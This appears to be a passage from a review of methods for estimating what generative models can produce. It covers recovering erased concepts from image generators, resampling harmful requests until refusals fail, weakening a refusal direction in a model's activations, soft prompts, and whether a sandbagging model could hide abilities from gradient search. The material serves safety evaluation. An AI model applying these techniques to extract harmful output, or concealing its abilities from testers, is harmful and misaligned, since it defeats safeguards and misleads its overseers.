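| Invented word, tuned on the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Inverted noise from the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| Inverted noise from the original model, empty prompt | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
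| Inverted noise from the original model, prompt naming the object | 39.5 | 34.7 | 28.0 |

Invented words were much less effective when tuned on the original model, and against Receler they did no better than a plain prompt. Inverted noise transferred much better. With noise from the original model, naming the object in the prompt made it less likely to appear than leaving the prompt empty, presumably because the name triggers the erasure, while an empty prompt gives a text-based erasure method little to act on.

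An attacker could therefore prepare the noise on a public model and use it on a private model built from the public one, but only if the private service accepts a noise array as input.

### Did the picture come from the noise?

The starting noise in Stable Diffusion 1.4 contains 16,384 numbers, as many as an encoded picture. Inversion might therefore store the picture in the noise and read it back out, with the model contributing very little.

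Xiang and colleagues showed that this can happen when they ran ordinary inversion on an untrained network with random weights. The network still reproduced recognisable pictures, including close copies of portraits of Taylor Swift.

Suppose, for example, that a network always predicts zero noise. Inversion then multiplies the picture's code by a small number, √ā_T, where T is the last step. Generation divides by the same number, which restores the original picture.

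*Image2StyleGAN* (Abdal et al., 2019) gave evidence of this problem before diffusion models became popular. It used StyleGAN, an older type of generator that turns a latent vector into a picture in a single pass. Abdal and colleagues took a version trained only on human faces and searched for latents that would reproduce 25 pictures of faces, cats, dogs, paintings and cars. The search reproduced all five kinds reasonably well, with only slightly worse results for the others than for faces. Since a search can get a car from a generator trained only on faces, getting a church from a model this way doesn't prove that the model retains knowledge of churches.

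One control is to check whether the noise looks random. The network that always predicts zero would fail this check, because its starting array is much too short, in the sense that its squared numbers add up to too little. Xiang and colleagues found the same shrinkage in the random network. They built a check against it into their method, TINA+, which inverts with an empty prompt. For a code with D numbers, the expected squared length at step t is

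ā_t · ‖z₀‖² + (1 − ā_t) · D

where ‖z₀‖² is the squared length of the picture's code. TINA+ penalises arrays that fall more than ten standard deviations below this value. With the penalty, the random network's copies became much worse, and in the three Taylor Swift examples shown, a face recogniser no longer identified her.

TINA+ recovered nudity from erased versions of Stable Diffusion in 91.7% of cases, churches in 89.5% and Van Gogh's style in 66.8%, averaged over eight erasure methods for each concept. After erasure with STEREO, it recovered churches in 78% of cases, while none of five text-based attacks did so in more than 10%. These results are better evidence than plain inversion gives that the erased models retained the concepts, because TINA+ did much worse on a network that had learned nothing.

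But this check measures only length, and so does the likelihood score that Rusanovsky and colleagues used, because it depends on the numbers in the array only through the sum of their squares. An array with a faint imprint of the picture can have exactly the length of a random one and pass both tests. There is some reason to suspect an imprint. The different arrays that Rusanovsky and colleagues found for one picture had an average cosine similarity of roughly 0.2 to 0.4, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means pointing the same way. For two independent random arrays of this size, the similarity would rarely exceed 0.02. The picture itself could explain the similarity, but so could a pattern common to all inverted noise.

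Another control is to invert a picture that the model can't have learned. Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a photograph of a church into small patches, shuffled them and inverted the result in a model with churches erased. The copy was poor, at 15 decibels. The recovered noise scored 23,890, about seven standard deviations above a typical random draw, while the noise for the intact photograph scored 23,050, about two below. This suggests that inversion doesn't reproduce every picture equally well. Yet when the researchers put the patches of the copy back in order, its CLIP match with the word "church" was only 10% lower than the original photograph's, although a classifier no longer recognised a church. The test used only one picture, and a shuffled photograph is much stranger than an ordinary picture of something the model never saw.

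The most convincing control would be a second generator trained on the same data with the concept left out. If inversion redrew churches just as well on that model, success on an erased model would not be evidence of memory. Rusanovsky and colleagues, Lu and colleagues, and Weng and colleagues didn't run this control, and all the erased models they tested began as Stable Diffusion 1.4. The random network in *TINA+* has learned neither the concept nor anything else, which makes it easier to tell apart from a trained model. Abdal and colleagues' face generator comes closest to this control, and the search succeeded even though that model lacked the concept.

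Without this control, some figures are hard to interpret. For tench, the average quality of the copies in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* was 31.41 decibels for the original model and all seven erased ones. Either none of the methods removed anything, or the measure doesn't depend on what the model has retained.

Weng and colleagues tested a defence that finds the region where the erased object is forming early in generation and replaces that part of the array with fresh noise. With inverted noise from the erased model and an empty prompt, this reduced how often the object appeared from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler. This suggests that much of what produced the object was in that part of the array. In the remaining cases, the model may have redrawn the object from its surroundings, or the defence may have missed part of it.

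An input that restores a concept across many pictures is stronger evidence that the model kept the concept, because the input can't store each picture. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested such an input by changing the model's activations. They compared the original model's activations on pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "cat" and "dog", and built a fixed adjustment from a few dozen features of the difference. They then added it to the erased model's activations on scenes they hadn't used to build it. After erasure with UCE, cats returned in 76% of test pictures, compared with none when they applied the same values to randomly chosen features. Most styles and copyrighted characters rarely returned. Van Gogh's style appeared in at most 15% of pictures and Monet's in none. Shi and colleagues still caution that the erased model may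 be building the concept from information supplied by the original model.

How often Van Gogh's style reappears after ESD varies widely with the search. A style detector recognised it in 88% of the pictures that Rusanovsky and colleagues redrew from inverted noise, and in 60% with TINA+. Textual inversion, which tunes far fewer numbers, reached 8% in Xiang and colleagues' comparison, and the fixed adjustment reached 0% or 12%, depending on the version of ESD. The studies used different pictures and thresholds, so the exact figures aren't comparable. Still, searches that could store a whole picture did far better than those that couldn't, as we'd expect if much of the success came from the input. Textual inversion's 71.2% for objects after UCE is stronger evidence that the model kept the concept, because one short vector had to work from many random starting points.

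### What people can reach

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, offer a way to separate what a model can produce from what a person typing prompts can get out of it. Suppose someone has a goal, and each possible picture has a value according to how well it meets that goal. The shortfall between the best possible picture and the one the person ends up with splits into two parts:

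best possible − obtained = (best possible − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − obtained)

The first part is the producibility gap, which no skill with the model can close. The second is the steerability gap, which remains because the person can't find the right input.

To measure steerability alone, Vafa and colleagues had each model generate a picture and asked a participant to recreate it with the same model. Since the model had just made the goal picture, the producibility gap was zero. The study used ten image generators, 554 goal pictures and 277 participants, who had five attempts at each picture. Other people judged 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory and were very satisfied with only 10%. Practice helped little, as the fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

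Much of the improvement may have been luck. The researchers asked a chatbot to reword each participant's first prompt without seeing the goal. The best of these blind rewrites achieved 52% of the participants' improvement with the same number of attempts, and 87% with 20 attempts.

In a further test on eight of the models, participants could choose the seed as well as the prompt. This made no significant difference to their average similarity score, which was 0.674 with the choice and 0.672 without it (higher means more similar). That isn't surprising, because one of the models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, has about 4.3 billion seeds, and a seed's number doesn't indicate what picture it will produce. Someone who can only enter seed numbers also can't supply the arrays that inversion finds.

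In Vafa and colleagues' tests, restricting a model to fewer seeds made it easier to steer but worse at matching pictures from other models. A model with only one possible output would be almost useless, even though it would be perfectly steerable.

In another experiment, 500 people used Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some rewrote their prompts, while others chose between their current picture and two variations that the program made by changing the latent noise. When the program had also learned how large to make the changes, pictures improved on average more than twice as much from first to last as they did with rewritten prompts. Both groups used the same weights, so a new interface alone can bring people closer to what a model can produce.

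These participants were all trying to match one particular picture, so their success rate does not measure the model's propensity in ordinary use. It may also understate what a person could do with a looser goal, because someone who wants any realistic picture of a banned subject would accept many different outputs.

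## Repeated sampling from a single prompt

The simplest way to search for what a language model can produce is to run the same prompt many times with different random seeds. Anyone using that prompt and those settings might get any of the resulting outputs by chance. The experiment therefore gives evidence about both the model's capability and its propensity for that prompt.

A choice among seeds, like a short text prompt, can supply very little of the information in a long output. Someone who picks the best of 10,000 answers contributes at most log₂(10,000), or about 13 bits.

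If a single draw succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. Draws with different seeds are independent, so all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

An output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per draw has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 draws. It appears once on average, but some sets of 10,000 draws contain it more than once and about 37% don't contain it. A tester needs about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing it.

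Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much repeating a harmful request matters for chatbots that usually refuse. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, with no special wording to get past refusals. Each model answered each request once, always choosing the most likely token, and then 10,000 times at a temperature of 1. Another language model judged which answers were harmful. The table gives the percentage of requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

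| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Some of the increase may come from the judge. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, this would hardly affect a test with one answer per request. But in a test with 10,000 answers per request, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the chatbot never gave a harmful answer.

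### The pass@k measure

Researchers who test models on maths and programming call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k, and usually report its average over a set of problems. To estimate it for one problem, a tester can draw n answers, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. The estimate is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include a correct one:

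pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With two correct answers out of 100, pass@10 is about 19%.

The ranking of two models can reverse as k grows. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a test on any attempt, while another always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest. The second model leads at k = 1, by 20% to 10%. At k = 50 it still scores 20%, while the first scores 99.5%.

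When k is large, a model can also get a high pass@k score by guessing at random. On questions with four options, random guessing fails 75% of the time, so its score at k = 16 is 1 − 0.75^16, or about 99%. The answer to such a question contains only two bits of information, and picking the best of 16 attempts can supply four. Having more possible answers doesn't always prevent this. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a popular test for language models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Guessing evenly among them has a 64% chance of getting a given question right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

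Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the correct attempt. Someone who wants a working program can run each candidate, but someone who wants a working poison recipe can't easily check a thousand of them, so a high pass@k may be of little use to that person.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Developers often train reasoning models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This greatly improves scores at k = 1. Researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more often, and pass@k results have become the main evidence.

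Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For maths, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. The trained models solved more problems with one sample per problem (k = 1) on every benchmark, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. In a separate experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but pass@256 fell.

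On AIME problems from 2024, a base model could also solve nearly all the problems that its trained version solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training concentrates probability on solutions the base model already produces and loses some others. Less varied output explains only part of the loss, because the trained model still trailed when they raised its temperature to make its answers as varied as the base model's. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by distillation, which means learning from a stronger model's written solutions, beat its base model at every k.

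Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, since they help most at large k. Yue and colleagues used three corrections:

- They tested programming as well as maths, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. The pattern was the same.
- They removed multiple-choice questions from the tests that involved pictures.
- They read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME problems, the base model had one for five of the six they could judge, and the trained model for four of six.

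The AIME samples are too small to support firm conclusions, but guessing clearly doesn't explain most of the GSM8K successes. Valid written steps also don't prove that the model used them to reach its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) describes a test that cuts a model's reasoning short and measures how much its answer changes. After reinforcement learning, answers depended less on the written reasoning in 19 of 40 tasks.

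Later work partly supports Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but these problems were well within its reach, since it solved them in 23.5% of single attempts on average. The paper also reports that longer training produced a modest gain in reasoning, on top of a much larger gain from learning to format answers correctly.

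*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the right kind of training can add abilities. Its proposed test, a reasonable one, is whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model couldn't, given the same large number of attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble passing this test because the model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. In one of Yue and colleagues' experiments, for example, the model made eight attempts at each problem per training step. If each attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the model would see a correct solution in fewer than 1% of those steps. The paper addresses this with a curriculum that arranges the training problems so that some prepare the model for others.

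The evidence favours Yue and colleagues for fairly short training on small, open models. They don't settle whether much longer training would eventually enable a model to do things its base model can't.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2. The ability looks new if the base model gets 1,024 attempts, because it has only about a 1% chance of solving the problem. But it would almost certainly succeed given a million attempts, and then training seems to have made an existing ability more reliable. The change matters for risk assessment either way, because few users will try anything 100,000 times.

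### Importance sampling

Counting successes becomes expensive when they are rare. To estimate a rate of 1 in a million to within about 10%, a tester needs roughly 100 successes and therefore 100 million answers. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then correcting for the alteration. Angell and colleagues' version has five steps:

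1. **Find a direction linked to refusal.** They record the chatbot's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in the space of activations.
2. **Weaken it.** They remove part of the activations' component along this direction, which makes the chatbot comply more often.
3. **Keep the altered model close to the original.** They can blend the two models' token probabilities, or let the altered model write only the first few tokens and the original write the rest. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests.
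4. **Draw answers from the altered model.** The judge marks each answer as harmful or not.
5. **Correct each harmful answer.** They divide the original model's probability of writing that exact answer by the altered model's. The ratio is the answer's weight.

The estimated rate is the sum of the harmful answers' weights divided by the number of all answers drawn, k:

estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

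For each answer xᵢ, p is its probability under the original model, q its probability under the altered one, and h is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose the original chatbot gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered one does so half the time. In the ideal case, the alteration makes every harmful answer 5,000 times more likely, so each gets a weight of 1/5,000. In 1,000 draws from the altered chatbot, about 500 answers are harmful. Their weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives 1 in 10,000, the original chatbot's rate.

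The estimate is right on average if the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. Individual estimates can still be badly wrong. Suppose the original gives two kinds of harmful answer equally often, but the altered model almost always gives the first kind. Most estimates will then be about half the true rate. Occasionally the sample will include an answer of the second kind, whose very large weight will make the estimate far too high.

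Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, about 5% of the number direct sampling needed. For flattery and invented facts, the method was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size.

The paper's reference values came from 10,000 direct draws, so the lowest possible nonzero rate was 1 in 10,000. Even ten successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Some of the paper's estimates are far lower, including 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on one question, and are too low to check against the reference draws. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

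### Weighted ensembles

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare event without altering the model. They start many answers at once, with equal weights that add up to one. Every few tokens, they group the unfinished answers by how likely each seems to end in the event. They then copy answers in small groups and drop some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. Their estimate is the total weight of the finished answers in which the event occurred.

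This estimate is right on average no matter how the tester sorts the answers, but poor sorting makes it very unreliable. Liu and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, by estimating how often one opening led to a toxic story. With random sorting, 91% of runs found no toxic story. Sorting by the model's activations early on and by a toxicity score later gave the best results.

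With three such settings, the average of 40 runs came within about 4% of the reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000. The data are too noisy to confirm agreement that close. The reference rate comes from 13 toxic stories in 1,048,576 direct samples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000. The standard deviation across individual runs was also at least 2 in 100,000, which is larger than the rate itself.

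In the best case, the method was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. On the same task, Angell and colleagues' importance sampling method gave a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000, which is worse than the roughly 2.9 in 100,000 that direct sampling would give with the same number of samples. However, this task used a small story-writing model, which is very different from the chatbots their method worked on. Liu and colleagues compared the methods on three kinds of harmful request, using Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 samples per run. The weighted ensemble's average error was 14% to 26%, against 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method, but each average came from only five runs.

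Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when a tester later widens the definition of the event. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the reference rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate 58% too low when it reused the old samples, because they were concentrated on the original event. The weighted ensembles that used activations gave estimates within about 2% of the new reference rate.

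### Trajectory sampling and iterative unalignment

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt transition path sampling, a method from physics. They take a finished answer, cut it at a random point and have the model write a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the result, favouring answers that score higher on the property of interest. Repeating this many times produces a chain of increasingly unusual answers. They combine chains run with different strengths of this preference, then correct for it to recover the rates at which the original model produces such answers.

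The researchers used the method to estimate how often TinyStories-8M writes text that is very hard to read. The chains reached stories far harder to read than any in about four million direct samples, including one that repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. But the researchers had no independent rates to check the rarest results against, and doubling the length of the chains changed some of those estimates by nearly 100%.

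Yang, Mittal and colleagues (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026) built a better test by choosing events whose rates they could calculate precisely, such as a particular token appearing in a short text. For each text, they added up the probabilities the model gave that token at each step, stopping once it appeared. The average of these sums over many texts gives the token's rate, even if it never appears in any of them. With about a million texts, they measured rates near 1 in a billion with a standard error of about 1%.

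Their own method, iterative unalignment, is a form of importance sampling that retrains a copy of the model instead of steering its activations. Training rewards the copy for making the event more likely and penalises it for moving away from the original. The penalty grows when the importance weights become too uneven, since that suggests the copy is concentrating on a few ways of producing the event.

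Yang and colleagues compared it with trajectory sampling on five tokens in ten-token texts from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model. They gave trajectory sampling 38% more computing time, but didn't tune it for each token. All figures in the table are rates per million.

| Reference rate | Trajectory sampling | Iterative unalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 616 | 600 | 619 |
| 11.5 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| 1.78 | 0 | 2.42 |
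| 0.118 | 0 | 0.094 |
| 0.0144 | 0 | 0.0129 |

Trajectory sampling never produced the three rarest tokens. Its standard convergence check can still look satisfactory in such cases, so a tester who trusted it would have reported a rate of zero.

For tokens that appear in fifty-token texts at rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, iterative unalignment needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten of the true rate 95% of the time, while direct sampling needed about 92 million. Even including the compute used to train the copy of the model, iterative unalignment took about 950 times less compute. For a common event, with a rate of 0.26%, it took about 60 times more compute than direct sampling because training used far more than the few samples it saved would have.

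These events are much simpler than real failures. To train the copy, Yang and colleagues need a score that rises as the event gets closer. A token's own probability works as the score for that token, but there is no obvious score for an AI agent deleting important data. They suggest scoring a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command, though in preliminary tests the estimates got worse as the score and the event diverged. They also used models with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and the gains were smaller on the larger model.

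### Other prompts and ordinary use

Even a perfect estimate for one prompt may say little about a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had a chatbot reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get past refusals. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated Phi-4's rate of harmful answers at about 1 in a million. For the most effective rewording, the estimate was 19%. No number of draws from the original question would have revealed this, because the extra risk came from the wording. (Methods that search for prompts can use such estimates to decide which wording to try next.)

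The rate in ordinary use also depends on which prompts people send, and the prompts in these studies aren't typical. To study flattery and invented facts, Angell and colleagues used leading questions, because typical questions would produce such answers too rarely to measure a reference rate by direct sampling.

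## Soft prompts, and whether a search finds an ability or supplies it

Repeated sampling doesn't change the prompt, so it can't reach outputs that are extremely rare for that prompt. Tuning a soft prompt is a much stronger search. The tester adds a few vectors to the model's input and adjusts their values until the model does what the tester wants. But these vectors can hold much more information than a seed or a short text prompt, so a success may show only what the tester put into the model.

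### How to train a soft prompt

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant introduced this kind of soft prompt in 2021 as a cheap alternative to retraining a model. The tester needs access to the model's weights and a set of example tasks with correct answers. Training repeats four steps:

1. Insert n vectors, which may start as random numbers, among the vectors for an example's text.
2. Run the model and calculate the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives each correct token, averaged over tokens.
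3. Work backwards through the layers to find how a small change to each number in the n vectors would change the loss.
4. Move each of those numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and leave the weights alone.

Fine-tuning, the usual way to retrain a finished model, follows the same steps but adjusts weights instead of inputs. With natural logarithms, a loss of ℓ means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e^(−ℓ), so a loss of 2.3 corresponds to about 10% and a loss of 0.1 to about 90%.

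### Conditional distance

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes using the number of vectors to measure how accessible a behaviour is. The conditional distance from a model M to a behaviour is

C(M, D, T) = the smallest n for which L(M, D, n) ≤ T

Here D is a set of examples of the behaviour, L(M, D, n) is the model's loss on them with n tuned vectors, and T is the loss that counts as success. Nordby regards the behaviour as natural to the model if one vector is enough to reach T, and as distant if it takes hundreds. If no number is enough, the model may not support the behaviour through its inputs at all.

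Many tasks have no obvious value for T. For these, Nordby looks for saturation, the point at which one more vector no longer helps much:

S(M, D) = the smallest n for which L(M, D, n) − L(M, D, n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the smallest improvement worth counting. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, but then any improvement at all would satisfy the condition.)

Nordby ran the experiments on a single graphics card, using models with 70 million to 1.1 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. The table gives the loss on data not used for tuning. The first four rows are for Pythia-410M, the chess row is for Pythia-160M, and the last row is for the chat version of TinyLlama-1.1B.

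| Task | No vectors | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict ordinary text | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Repeat a one-token string | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat a nine-token string | 15.5 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.002 |
| Find a path through a grid | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| Predict chess games | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| Predict ordinary text after chat training | 2.334 | 2.354 | 2.307 | 2.296 | 2.294 |

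The first row is a check. Pythia's developers had already trained it to predict this kind of text, so no prompt should have helped, and none did. Nordby suggests that a large improvement on such a test could be a warning that a model is predicting worse than it can. The experiments didn't include a model known to underperform in this way, so they don't show whether the test would detect one.

Simple repetition needed very few vectors, while performance on chess kept improving with far more vectors than the table shows. With 1,024 vectors, Pythia-160M reached a loss of 0.91, equivalent to assigning about 40% probability to a typical token, but it still had trouble writing legal moves. Nordby concludes that the model may have no significant chess ability, only some mechanisms that a prompt can reuse to get surface features right, such as the notation. It's also possible that the model had more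 chess ability but couldn't use it in this notation.

By that stage, the prompt was a large addition to the model. For chess and pathfinding, Nordby tuned a small network for each vector instead of tuning the vector directly. Each network calculated its vector from details such as the players' ratings. For 1,024 vectors, these networks contain about 100 million adjustable numbers, compared with 160 million in the model itself.

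The soft prompts in the last row were meant to undo chat training and restore the model's original habit of simply continuing text. Without a soft prompt, the chat model's loss was 0.025 higher than the original model's. With a soft prompt of 64 vectors tuned for each model, the gap was 0.009, about two-thirds smaller. The chat model remained much more likely to write dialogue, but it engaged in questionable behaviour more readily while playing the assistant.

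These distances are rough estimates. Pythia-410M did worse at pathfinding with 64 vectors than with 16, and a five-token string was harder to repeat than a nine-token one. Nordby attributes these results to unstable or incomplete training, since most runs stopped before the loss had levelled off. If a prompt of n vectors succeeds, the true distance is at most n, but if training fails to find one, the distance could still be n or less.

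### Can a model hide an ability from this search?

Nordby argues that a differentiable model "cannot hide features of its implementation from soft prompts", because gradient descent was able to train the model. That conclusion is too strong, but the argument is partly convincing for a model that deliberately underperforms in conversation. A person writing prompts by hand has to guess what might work, while a soft-prompt search uses the model's gradients to choose what to try next.

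Gradient descent built the model by changing its weights, but a soft prompt can change only the model's input. This is why retraining could reverse the sort order in Petrov's experiment but a tuned prefix couldn't.

Gradients also give only local information. Suppose an ability is behind a gate whose output is the larger of 0 and s − 0.99, where s runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the input matches a secret pattern. When s is below 0.99, small changes to the input leave the gate's output at zero, so the gradient doesn't show how to open it. Developers could train such a gate by gradient descent because they would have examples containing the pattern, but a tester without those examples might never find it.

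The search also needs correct answers to tune towards. Testers can collect millions of chess games, but they may have few worked examples of a dangerous task, and none of a task that no human can do.

None of Nordby's experiments used a model trained to conceal an ability, so they can't settle whether a search finds an ability or supplies it. The experiments on image generators with erased concepts come closer. Textual inversion, which also tunes a single vector, recovered objects after some erasure methods but not others. Where it failed, we can't tell from the failure alone whether the model could no longer produce the object or the search had missed it.

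### How much one vector can hold

One of the strings in Nordby's repetition task was "the great and terrible meowster jones". Pythia is unlikely to have learned this phrase in training. The soft prompt supplied the words, and the model supplied only the ability to repeat them. If a tester tuned a soft prompt until a model printed a particular poison recipe, the recipe might also have come from the soft prompt.

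Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a prompt can supply. For each text, they put a single vector in front of it and tuned that vector until the model, with its weights fixed, predicted at least 99% of the text's tokens correctly. With Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for passages from old books up to 1,568 tokens long, which is more than a thousand words.

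The model might have memorised old books, so the researchers also used fan fiction published after the models' release. The limit was again 1,568 tokens. For sequences of words drawn at random from a list of 100,000, it was 792 tokens. The model could not have learned those random sequences in training, so the information that distinguished one from another must have come from the vector.

A vector for Llama-3.1-8B contains 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits each it can hold 65,536 bits. The model's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so specifying one token takes at most log₂(128,256), or about 17 bits, and specifying 1,568 tokens takes about 26,600 bits. The vector therefore has almost two and a half times the space needed to store the whole passage, even if the model knew nothing about English.

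In practice, the vectors used much less than their full capacity. Kuratov and colleagues measured how much each vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text it encoded. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average reduction was about 4,900 bits for books, 4,800 for fan fiction and 4,500 for random words. A vector conveyed nearly the same amount of information whatever the text, but it could encode longer passages of real prose than of random words because the model could predict much of the prose unaided.

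By these figures, twenty vectors at 4,900 bits each can supply about 12 kilobytes, rather than the 164 kilobytes their raw size would allow. That is still far more than a typical recipe takes up. Kuratov and colleagues found that capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and they estimate that 128 vectors could make Llama-3.1-8B reproduce all of *The Hobbit*.

They also complicate comparisons of conditional distance between models. One vector conveyed about 400 bits to Pythia-160M, a twelfth of what it conveyed to Llama-3.1-8B. A larger model may need fewer vectors for a task because it is closer to being able to do it, as Nordby's measure assumes, or because each vector can supply more information. Counting bits instead of vectors would help separate these explanations.

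A model that writes one token at a time can use its earlier tokens to predict the next one, which might explain part of the result. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, removed that help by having the model predict every token of a text at once. The input was two tuned vectors, with the second repeated to fill the remaining positions. Llama-3.1-8B still reproduced up to 724 tokens of natural text and 512 tokens of random words.

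### Brittle steering

*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) showed that the 99% accuracy in the cramming experiments can fall sharply when the model has to continue from its own output. Kuratov and colleagues had supplied the correct preceding text before each prediction, so one mistake didn't affect the next. Without that correction, an early mistake can ruin everything after it, and the few remaining errors tended to fall on the first two tokens. For passages of 1,568 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy dropped from 99.96% to an average of 40%, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points.

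Tarasov and colleagues solved this by adding one token of the text at a time and retuning the vector until the model reproduced everything so far without error. They stopped when a fixed amount of tuning was no longer enough. The model then reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens per vector exactly while writing freely, so the large capacity is real.

The researchers then tested whether the model could use the information in the vector. They took multiple-choice questions, tuned a vector to reproduce each question's opening text, and put the vector in front of that text. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 62% to 41% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and from 64% to 43% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Guessing gives 25%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge where the model had to write its answers, accuracy fell almost to zero. The original text was still in the prompt,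 so a vector that simply repeated its meaning should have done no harm. A random vector in the same place did little damage.

In a further experiment, Tarasov and colleagues stopped the model from attending to the vector in its first several layers. Accuracy on HellaSwag recovered, but the model could no longer reproduce the text. They call this "brittle steering", meaning that the vector pushes the early layers into producing one fixed sequence and disrupts their normal processing, without giving the model knowledge it can apply.

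This result applies to vectors tuned to produce a single text, and a prompt tuned on thousands of varied questions might work quite differently. But it shows that when a tester tunes a soft prompt until a model recites a dangerous document, the recitation is not evidence that the model knew the document beforehand or could answer a question about it afterwards.

### Inputs that reprogram a network

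A prompt can also supply a method that works on new cases. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, showed this with six networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They placed a small picture of one to ten squares in the middle of a larger image and tuned the pixels around it. They assigned each number to an unrelated category, so that "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. With the tuned pixels, the networks counted the squares correctly in 98% to nearly 100% of 100,000 pictures.

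Each network used the same frame of pixels for every picture, so the frame couldn't contain the answers, but its more than 260,000 adjustable numbers could specify a procedure. The same technique made the networks classify handwritten digits that weren't used in tuning, with 95% to 98% accuracy. Accuracy stayed at about 97% when the researchers scrambled the digits' pixels in a fixed way, which removed any resemblance to photographs. The networks therefore weren't relying on the digits' similarity to objects they had learned to recognise.

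The networks' training mattered, even though nobody had trained them to count squares or read digits. When Elsayed and colleagues repeated the digit experiment on six networks with random weights, five scored between 10%, the score expected from guessing, and 45%. The sixth reached 93%, almost as high as its trained version. The researchers caution that the other five may have scored lower because of something like badly scaled random weights, which made the search harder.

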